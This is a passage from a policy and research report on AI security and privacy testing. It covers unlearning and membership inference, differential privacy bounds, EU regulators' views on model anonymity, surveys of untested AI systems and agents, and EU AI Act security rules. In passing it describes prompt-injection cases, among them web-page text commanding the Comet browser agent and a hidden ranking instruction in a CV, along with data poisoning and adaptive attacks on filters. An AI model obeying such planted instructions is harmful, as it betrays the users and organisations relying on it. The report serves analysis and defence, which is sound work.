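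In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found that the usual tests of unlearning, which apply one attack to all records, overstated how well it worked. Attacks fitted to each record were much stronger. Several unlearning methods also made some records safer but exposed others in doing so.

Material supposedly deleted from a language model can return by accident. Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer digits to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful. The model retained on average 21 percent of what it was supposed to forget, and 83 percent after they rounded the parameters to 4 bits. The unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding often undid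 it.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of training any given model. $\delta$ allows for a small chance that this guarantee fails. $\delta$ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published one random record in full could count as private.

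The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $D$ contain the record and $D'$ leave it out, and let $S$ be all the models about which the attacker would say "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

With $\delta$ close to zero and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the limits are:

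| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no useful limit (the formula gives 298%) |

Swapping $D$ and $D'$ in the definition gives a second limit, but at $\varepsilon=8$ it only limits the attacker to identifying at most 99.97 percent of members. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without stating $\varepsilon$ therefore promises very little. The definition also protects one record at a time, so if a person contributed eight photos and each is protected with $\varepsilon=1$, the person is protected only with $\varepsilon=8$.

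Auditors can also use the inequality in reverse to check the software. If an attack finds 30 percent of canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 300$, or about 5.7, allowing for sampling error. A developer who had claimed $\varepsilon=1$ would have to look for a mistake in the proof or the code.

DP-SGD, the usual method for training with differential privacy, limits how far each record can move the parameters in one step and then adds random noise. A guarantee near $\varepsilon=1$ often requires enough noise to make the model much less accurate, so developers try defences without guarantees. They often justify these defences by comparing them with an old or badly tuned version of DP-SGD. In the original papers on the five retested defences, no DP-SGD model classified more than 80 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

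Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy instead and reached 91 percent, with so little noise that $\varepsilon$ exceeded 100 million. The formal guarantee was worthless at that level, but the other defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. This result rests on failed attacks rather than a proof, so it deserves the same caution as adversarial training for image classifiers. When they pushed DP-SGD to about 92 percent accuracy, it offered no reasonable privacy either. Some memorisation may be unavoidable at that accuracy, since they cite a proof that, when data contains many rare cases, a classifier must memorise some of them to be as accurate as possible.

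### Does a model contain personal data at all?

European regulators disagreed about whether a trained model is itself personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that it isn't, because a language model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, not information about a particular person. Under this view, people could still demand access to or deletion of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but those rights wouldn't apply to the model.

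In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose job is to make sure that countries apply the GDPR consistently, whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that they aren't always, because parameters may still hold the original information in mathematical form, even though they look nothing like the original records. A model isn't anonymous if somebody could extract that information by reasonable means. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

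The extraction attacks support the EDPB's position. A lack of readable names does not make a model anonymous, just as it does not make a compressed file anonymous. Hamburg's argument is stronger when a model only guesses personal information. A model that has learned how income varies with age and postcode may correctly guess the salary of someone who was not in its training data.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover both datasets and models, offer a way to tell whether a conclusion about a person comes from that person's data or from the population at large. The test compares a model produced from all the data with one produced without, for example, John Smith's records. If both models support the same conclusion about Smith, it comes from the population, but if only the first does, it comes from his data and the model may relate to him in the legal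 sense. LiRA and differential privacy use the same comparison, so testers already have tools for answering this legal question.

Membership inference can reveal a diagnosis if it shows that a patient's record was in a clinic's data, but it may reveal nothing that matters if it shows that a public web page was in the training data. The draft guidelines account for this difference with the question of whether an inference could affect the person's rights and interests.

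### What the EDPB accepts as evidence

Under the 2024 opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood, for any data subject, that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access to the model.

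The developer has to document the case. The EDPB suggests that authorities look for:

- the steps taken to limit or remove personal data before training, and techniques such as differential privacy during it
- the threat model behind those steps
- measures of how likely re-identification is, given current attacks
- reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results

Tests of a model's anonymity might include membership inference, extraction of training data and attempts to reconstruct records. The EDPB warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A data protection authority may demand more from a public model than from one that only a company's own staff can use. If the developer's documents don't convince the authority that the model is anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's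 duty to demonstrate compliance.

The opinion gives developers little help in deciding whether a particular model passes. It sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", no false-positive rate at which to measure and no acceptable $\varepsilon$. It doesn't specify how much computing power the tester should assume, nor does it require attacks adapted to the model's defences, and it describes its own list as neither binding nor complete. Two honest laboratories could test the same model with different attacks and reach opposite conclusions.

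The EDPB says that if a developer gathered data unlawfully but later shows that the finished model is anonymous and that using it involves no personal data, the earlier violation shouldn't affect the lawfulness of that use. A weak test of anonymity could therefore shield the model's use from the consequences of how the developer got the data.

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026, which replace advice from 2014, fill some of the gaps. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* reports that the consultation was to run until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it, and an attack can succeed by exposing just one. A developer therefore couldn't defend a model by showing that the average risk of exposure is low.

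An example in the draft also uses reasoning similar to that behind a low false-positive rate. Someone uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of a large organisation's staff and gets one right, but can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful attack, because the attacker can't confidently say anything about any individual. It also advises against assuming that nobody would want to attack, since motives change and are hard to prove, and it expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. However, the draft doesn't set a numerical threshold.

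### The CNIL's method and its testing software

The CNIL's guidance gives developers a procedure for applying the opinion. (The French original appeared in July 2025, according to Bouguettaya's *France*, a review of the CNIL's AI guidance.) The developer first checks for warning signs, such as rare or duplicated records, names and faces in the data, or a model with many parameters relative to the amount of data. A language model trained on unfiltered web text shows enough of these signs to need attack tests. A model that shows none of them isn't necessarily safe.

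The CNIL expects attack tests in most cases and recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In its example, a hospital replaces patients' names with codes in medical reports, then uses the reports to further train a model that was trained on public text. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume the medical data is equally easy to extract, or try harder attacks to find out whether it is better protected. The result affects which safeguards the hospital needs.

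If the model itself fails the anonymity test, the developer can still put it inside a system that restricts access, filters answers and prevents anyone from copying the model. The CNIL accepts that the *use* of such a system may fall outside the GDPR, but it requires attack tests in every such case. That seems wise, because filters have performed poorly against attackers who adapt to them.

A conclusion that a model is anonymous can later turn out to be wrong, so the CNIL tells developers to keep checking it against new attacks. If someone extracts personal data, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and in serious cases the CNIL can order the developer to retrain or delete the model. A developer who tested properly and documented the work may escape blame if the attack relied on an advance that nobody could have foreseen. This gives developers a good reason to test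 thoroughly, but they and the regulator may disagree about what was foreseeable.

Many companies lack the expertise to run such attacks. *PANAME* (2025) describes a project the CNIL announced in June 2025 to build shared software for running them. Its partners are ANSSI (the French cybersecurity agency), a government centre that studies digital platforms, and a public research programme. In March 2026 the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to try the software library, which runs extraction and re-identification tests on AI models. A common library would make results easier to compare and would catch careless mistakes. But it would have the same weakness as AutoAttack, because its set of attacks would be fixed. A defence like HAMP could do well on it if the only membership test were standard LiRA.

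### Personal data for whom?

The outcome also depends on whose ability to extract data counts. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that data in which codes replace names can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The European Commission then proposed adding a version of this rule to the GDPR. According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if it might pass the information on to someone who can.

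A company that downloads an AI model and lacks the skill to attack it might treat the model as anonymous, even if a later customer could extract names from it. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, however, if the company is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and the recipient may well be able to identify people, the data is personal for both of them.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the proposal narrows the definition further than the Court had. The article in National Law Review disagrees, arguing that they read one sentence of the judgment too broadly.

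The Council, which represents the member states' governments, largely sided with the regulators. On 21 October 2026 it agreed a negotiating position that keeps the current definition and adds a separate article on when coded data is personal, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament would begin once it had agreed its own position.

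## Systems whose security nobody has assessed: transport research and industry

The defences described so far have been tested, though many of the tests were poor. Many AI systems have no published security test. Urban transport research is a useful example because the EU's AI Act classifies AI safety components in road traffic management as high-risk.

### Language models in urban transport

Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, looked for security work in research that applies language models to transport. They searched the academic database Web of Science for papers containing both a transport term, such as "traffic management" or "smart city", and a language-model term, such as "large language model" or "GPT". The search returned 125 publications, and 35 remained after they removed duplicates, review articles and papers on other subjects.

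About half of the 35 papers are about forecasting, such as predicting traffic flow, taxi demand or where a person will go next. Others propose systems that help with decisions, such as how to dispatch trucks or time traffic lights.

Only two papers implement security measures, even partly. TrafficGPT, a traffic management system, protects the security and integrity of its data, and FleetWiz, which dispatches trucks, blocks invalid or harmful prompts. Five more papers discuss security but implement no measures, and the other 28, including one that uses GPT-5 and other models to optimise traffic lights, don't address it. Only one paper takes concrete steps on privacy, by considering it when choosing datasets.

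Conti and colleagues then scored the papers against the AI Act. They sorted its requirements into nine categories containing 28 items and kept the eight items that a researcher can influence while designing a system. They dropped duties such as human oversight and conformity assessment, which they consider applicable to commercial deployment. A paper scored 1 on an item it didn't mention, 2 if it only acknowledged the issue, 3 if it included a one-time test, 4 if it built in and documented structured measures, and 5 if it made those measures an automated part of development.

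| Requirement | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Defined accuracy metrics | 3.03 |
| Robustness and resistance to attack | 1.57 |
| Cybersecurity protection | 1.17 |
| Adversarial testing | 1.11 |
| Attack tests on the whole system | 1.09 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 1.06 |
| Watermarks on generated content | 1.03 |
| Summary of training data | 1.00 |

Nineteen papers scored a 3 on one of the first two requirements and a 1 on the other. Judging by the averages, the 3 was nearly always for accuracy. The typical paper therefore measures how well the system works but does not assess what an attacker could do to it.

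Conti and colleagues group three of the requirements (adversarial testing, cybersecurity protection and measures to reduce risk) as vulnerability evaluation. Across all 35 papers, the scores in this category add up to only 12 points above the minimum. Eight of those points belong to FleetWiz, the only paper with a partial vulnerability assessment, and at four pages it is too short to describe a test in much detail. No paper scored a 5 in this category, although Conti and colleagues argue that isolated top scores of 5 prove such testing is feasible. Given the average and spread they report, FleetWiz's scores can only have been 4, 4 and 3.

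The scale also measures how formal a test is, not how strong the attacks are, so a team that automatically reran a collection of old attacks could score well.

These are research prototypes, and some of the low scores mean little. A traffic forecast has little need for a watermark, and the three vulnerability items come from duties that the Act places on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The search terms didn't include "autonomous driving" or "security", so the survey probably missed much of the research on attacks against self-driving cars. A team may also have tested its system without mentioning it in the paper. Still, the survey shows that a city considering one of these systems would learn almost nothing from the paper about how well the system withstands attacks. The city could test some of the systems itself, since 13 of the 35 teams published their code.

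### AI products on the market

Developers of commercial AI agents often publish little about safety testing, even though their products have real users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and there was no public information about testing by outsiders for 23.

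Only four agents had their own system card, a published report on a system's safety and evaluation. Other developers rely on documents about the underlying model. Those documents can't show whether the agent built on it is secure.

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The eight kinds cover more than security, and include general risk evaluations and records of known incidents. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information on one. However, 18 of the 30 agents have a programme through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities.

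The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the agents have "frontier levels" of autonomy, but developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those. Once a user starts a task, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries it out without asking for approval. Perplexity had published research on limiting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing. In 2025, security researchers showed that they could give Comet commands through text on a web page.

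The index misses any tests that companies run but don't publish. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure is improving.

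### Why security goes untested

Security may go unassessed partly because researchers and companies have more to gain from showing that a system works than from showing how it fails. Ignorance of the risks probably doesn't fully explain the imbalance, because it also appears in AI systems built for security work. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers, reports that 95 percent of the systems could run fully autonomously, but only 13 percent had a layer of guardrails and only 13 percent had any point at which a human reviews the work. The role of incentives is a plausible inference, because none of these surveys measured what journals or customers reward.

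Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that a company will pay for a defence only if it costs less than the expected damage from the attack. Suppose an attack would cost a company €1 million and has a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is €20,000 a year, so the company has little reason to spend €50,000 a year on testing and defence. It has even less reason if most of the damage would fall on its users.

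Cost doesn't explain why so many groups report no test at all, since Google's researchers could use automated programs to develop a successful injection against Gemini for less than $10. Skilled human testing is expensive, though. Participants in Anthropic's first challenge spent more than 3,000 hours attacking its filters, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and a university group that forecasts taxi demand can't afford anything like that.

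Companies also tend not to publish their security tests, so others can't learn from or check them. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, says that a security firm ran a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports on two such tests of proprietary agents and notes that researchers have at best studied such systems from outside, with little view of their internal workings.

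Published tests can also be hard to use. *Gate AI* (2026), apparently written by the makers of a prompt injection filter, criticizes developers of such filters for choosing their own datasets, tuning their filters separately for each one and not disclosing the threshold at which they block a message. The makers of a competing product have an interest in making this criticism, but the mail filter example supports it.

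Many products also combine parts from several companies. HubSpot's agents run on OpenAI's models, and its customers decide what the agents may do. OpenAI can't foresee every use, and neither HubSpot nor its customers can inspect the model. Each company can test its own part and still miss an attack that depends on how the parts work together.

### Reporting flaws that have no patch

Software companies have an established way to disclose security flaws, built around Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list started in 1999. Someone who finds a bug reports it privately, the company gets an agreed period to fix it, and then the details become public. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue in the position paper *Mind the Gap* that this approach is "doomed to fail" for attacks on AI models.

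Suppose a user finds a string of text that makes a company's chatbot print parts of its training data. In ordinary software, a report could identify the faulty code for others to inspect, but the company probably keeps its model and data secret, so outsiders can't find the cause. The company can train the model to ignore that string, but a reworded version may still work, so the period agreed for fixing the problem may end without a real fix. Responsibility may also be unclear if the company adapted another developer's model, because the problem could come from either company's data.

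Bieringer and colleagues want public reports to record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit and in what kind of system, because general facts, such as that language models can leak training data, are already known. The kind of system matters because the same fault can be serious in one product and minor in another. A vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car, but at a supermarket checkout it might only mistake one kind of apple for another.

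The number of incidents could also overwhelm the response procedure used for software flaws. Engineers, lawyers and press officers may all work on one serious flaw, but an attack on an AI model can produce a new incident with every query.

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases of AI incidents in June 2025 and found only one devoted to AI security. Five relied on public sources such as press reports and research papers, and only three took reports directly. The CVE list still works for bugs in the software around a model, such as one it lists in TensorFlow, a library for building models.

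Under one proposal, an independent body would receive reports in confidence. If a company couldn't share its model, the body could confirm that the same attack works on a public one. Companies would also pool harmful inputs, so that they didn't each have to collect the same attacks, and release them in batches called "disclosure datasets" to give developers time to prepare. But a batch of old attacks supports only a static evaluation, and it would arrive too late to help against a jailbreak already circulating online.

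### Attacks that few deployments allow

Some of the missing tests may matter less than they seem to, because many attacks require access that outsiders don't have. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked on AI in industry between April and July 2023. They asked what outsiders could see or change, then compared the answers with what attackers need in the research literature. (Three of the four researchers also worked on *Mind the Gap*.)

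| Attack | Share of respondents whose system gave outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|
| Evasion with full access to the model | 4.1% |
| Evasion without access to the model's parameters | 34.6% |
| Poisoning through direct access to training data | 6.6% |
| Poisoning that plants a trigger, which the attacker later uses | 4.7% |
| Copying a model by querying it | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | 37.3% |
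| Inferring general properties of the training data from the parameters | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible against at least some respondents' systems, but Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often "too generous" to the attacker. Most of the poisoning studies they checked assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data, which few respondents' systems would allow. In most studies of evasion without inside access, the attacker needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 percent of respondents set a limit in that range, while about 16 percent allowed fewer than 100 queries and a similar share allowed any number.

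Grosse and colleagues suggest that this limited access may partly explain why few attacks on AI systems are known. Bieringer and colleagues say that ordinary cyber incidents are still more common than attacks on AI systems. A company with a small security budget may therefore be right to spend it on passwords and software updates first.

The argument is weaker for today's language models. Attacks now need less data and fewer queries than they did in 2023. In one experiment, 250 poisoned examples were enough, and successful searches in the 2025 retest of language-model defences took a median of 13 to 110 queries. The survey also excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, and it did not cover prompt injection. An attacker can plant instructions in an agent's mail just by sending an email. By the end of 2025, eight of the 30 agents in the index had known security incidents or reported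 concerns.

The percentages in the table may also be too low, because about a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the main questions about access. The limits on access don't seem to be a deliberate defence, since Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between how much respondents knew about security and how much access their systems gave outsiders. A company that restricts access for commercial reasons could later lift the restriction without considering the effect on security.

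The AI Act allows for such differences. Its cybersecurity article requires measures against poisoning and evasion only "where appropriate", a phrase that Grosse and colleagues consider crucial because not every attack is possible on every system. A forecasting model that no outsider can query or supply with data doesn't need the same tests as an agent that reads email, but its provider has to find out who has access before deciding which tests it needs.

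## The EU AI Act and the European standards for AI security

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against attack, but it doesn't specify how to test the protection. Suppose a company sells employers a tool for ranking job applications, which the Act treats as high-risk. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first, so the company adds an injection filter. As with the earlier mail filter, old injections get past it 1 percent of the time, but an attacker who has studied it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The company has tested it only against old injections, and whether that is enough to comply depends on which text the company has to satisfy.

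### What Article 15 demands

The main rule is paragraph 5 of Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* web page reproduces with a short summary. High-risk systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The paragraph then lists dangers specific to AI:

- poisoning of the training data
- poisoning of pre-trained components
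- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples, or evasion)
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The provider needs, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. In the recruitment tool, the filter is meant to prevent them. An alert when a weak CV gets a top score would help detect them, and removing that CV from the ranking would be a response. Retraining the model might resolve the weakness. Requiring a person to read every top-ranked application would limit the damage, which is roughly what "control" means here.

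The list doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV is plausibly an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. It's less clear whether jailbreaks are covered, because a recruiter who prompts the tool to do something its developer forbids is an authorised user and may not be an "unauthorised third party".

The word "appropriate" leaves providers to decide which of the listed attacks matter for their system, which measures suit the circumstances and risks, and what level of cybersecurity is enough. Some discretion over the choice of attacks is sensible, because outsiders' access varies widely between systems. Discretion over the level of protection is harder to defend when the article sets no attack success rate and doesn't specify what the attacker knows or can spend. The company could argue that a 1 percent attack success rate is appropriate, an authority could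 reply that 90 percent is not, and Article 15 provides no way to settle the dispute.

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system. But the provider picks the metrics and thresholds. A provider could truthfully report a "1 percent attack success rate on public injections", and only a well-informed buyer would recognize that this figure doesn't cover unpublished attacks.

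Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It doesn't name cybersecurity, so whether it covers benchmarks for attacks depends largely on what "robustness" means. Machine-learning researchers use the word for resistance both to deliberate attacks and to natural changes, such as data drifting away from the training data, as Nolte and co-authors explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Act mostly separates the two, covering errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. On a narrow reading, the Commission therefore has no clear duty to encourage benchmarks for attacks. Nolte and co-authors conclude that both requirements demand resilience against disruptions of performance, and they identify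 shortcomings in the wording of both.

### Article 55 and the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing. Providers must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure, which mostly means preventing theft of the parameters.

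This requires providers to attack the model, which Article 15 does not. It could still be read as permitting a static evaluation, since running a collection of old jailbreaks is a kind of adversarial testing. The phrase "standardised protocols" even suggests using the same test for every model. But "state of the art" supports a stricter reading, because researchers showed well before 2026 that old attacks reveal little about a new defence. A provider that ran only old attacks would have a weak case, though perhaps not a hopeless one.

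The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. A provider could hardly show this without testing its safeguards against attackers who adapt to them. Signatories also have to define which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including insiders. However, the Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust", so each provider has to propose a standard and justify it to the Commission's AI Office.

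A good test also needs somebody with the time and authority to run it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's eighth commitment, which divides responsibility for risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must get adequate staff, money, information and computing power. These resources would help a team whose job is to break its employer's safeguards, because the attacks it can run depend partly on how much computing power it has.

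Signing the Code doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards do, although the Commission presents the Code as comparable to them. The Commission had not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. In principle, the Commission could therefore hire skilled attackers to test whether a safeguard works, which would be more informative than arguing over the provider's own report.

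### Who checks a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark. There are two main procedures. Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own system and documentation, and signs a declaration of conformity. Under the other, a *notified body* (an outside organisation designated by a member state) examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

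Article 43 prescribes internal control for most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards, and otherwise need a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval procedure, which often involves an outside body.

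So nobody outside the company has to look at the recruitment filter before it goes on sale. National authorities can ask for the documents and investigate later, but by then the filter may have ranked thousands of applicants. Self-assessment has some advantages, since the provider knows the system best and takes legal responsibility for the declaration. But the developers of the image defences also knew their systems best, and most of them trusted tests that turned out to be wrong.

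*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible checklist for assessors. It divides the Act's obligations into eleven requirements and assigns concrete checks to each. Some checks are *controls*, which examine procedures and documents, and others are *tests* of how the system behaves.

For ordinary resilience, they list four checks: tests under extreme loads, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberately injected faults, and backup components. For robustness to attacks, they list only red-teaming, and the check is whether the provider conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. The recruitment company can pass this check because it ran adversarial tests, which may have uncovered some vulnerabilities.

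Buscemi and colleagues compiled the list from standards, guidance and an auditors' manual, and used research papers where those sources didn't specify technical procedures well enough. They don't present the list as exhaustive. An assessor could easily add questions about who designed the attacks and what they knew, but the checklist doesn't require this.

### How a standard becomes a presumption

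Most providers will want a more definite requirement than "appropriate". The Act therefore provides for harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers don't have to use the standard, but if they do, an authority that thinks the system falls short has to show why.

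An EU cybersecurity certificate can have a similar effect. Under Article 42, a high-risk system certified under a scheme created by the EU's Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, provided that the Official Journal lists the reference. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the certificate covers, so a certificate for only encryption and access control would create no presumption about adversarial examples. A weak requirement in a standard or a certification scheme would give the presumption to every provider that met it.

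In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. EN 18286, a standard on quality management, was the first to be cited in the EU's Official Journal, in October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers the provider's quality management system. A company can follow good procedures and still run a weak security test, so meeting the standard does not show that a system meets the security requirements in Article 15.

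On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards organisations draft the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders also have to pay to read the standards. Germany's standards institute, DIN, charges at least €149.80 for the draft cybersecurity standard (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

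### The draft cybersecurity standard

That draft, prEN 18282, is the document most likely to determine how providers test for Article 15. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the May 2026 version, which the two organisations sent to their members for comment. The German consultation ran until 15 July. CEN's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282* (2026), lists the draft as not harmonised, and in early December 2026 the cybersecurity part of Article 15 still had no harmonised standard.

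A provider following the draft would first describe the system's context, then identify its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. The provider would then choose measures, test them and document everything. For each danger listed in Article 15, the chapter on measures covers preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it.

The draft also fills some gaps in the Act. It defines direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instructions, and indirect prompt injection, where the instructions come from a document or web page. The rest of this report uses "prompt injection" to mean the indirect kind. The draft's definition of confidentiality attacks covers membership inference and attempts to extract a system's training data or hidden instructions.

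The draft also describes an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", whereas the Act refers to any input designed to make the model err. The draft's description would leave out a large sticker on a road sign or a thoroughly rewritten CV. Its separate definition of model evasion is broad enough to cover both, but a tester who relied only on the description of adversarial examples might only try changes too small to see.

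The testing chapter has separate clauses on poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-teaming, but two others will matter most for the recruitment company. The first covers what testers should assume the attacker knows. If the final standard requires them to assume an attacker who knows how the filter works, the company's 1 percent figure will not be enough. If providers may assume an attacker who doesn't, testing with a collection of old injections could be enough. The second covers acceptance criteria, and the issue is whether the standard sets a limit or lets providers choose their own.

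The testing chapter is about four pages long, which leaves little room for detailed procedures for systems as different as border controls and toys. The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but one of its principles lets a provider use an alternative when a specific technique isn't "reasonably attainable", as long as the technical documentation justifies it. This exception is fair to a small company that can't afford a method designed for a large one, but it could also become the standard excuse for skipping adaptive attacks, which take more skill and money than a ready-made collection of attacks. CEN and CENELEC can still change any of this, and the cover page carries a warning not to treat the draft as a European Standard.

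### Postponed duties and a new prohibition

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. The reasons included the missing standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

| Rules | In force from |
|---|---|
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
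| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready. If prEN 18282 is late again, the recruitment company will have to comply with Article 15 in December 2027 without a presumption of conformity.

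Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless the provider later changes their design significantly, though systems intended for public authorities are treated less favourably. An unchanged filter tends to become less secure as attackers learn how it behaves, but the exemption gives providers a reason not to fix it, because redesigning the system might bring it under the Act.

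Under the ban that started in December 2026, a tool's legality can already depend on how strong its safeguards are. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems made to produce such material. It also covers general image, video and audio tools if the forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the tool lacks adequate safeguards that "reliably prevent" it.

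The regulation's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, describe adequate safeguards as state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Their examples include filters and refusal training. A filter that fails 90 percent of the time against anyone who rewords a request doesn't reliably prevent the output. But its provider could argue that it does "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, and the law again doesn't prescribe a test. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so a single test before launch is not enough. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

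### Robustness of what, and to what?

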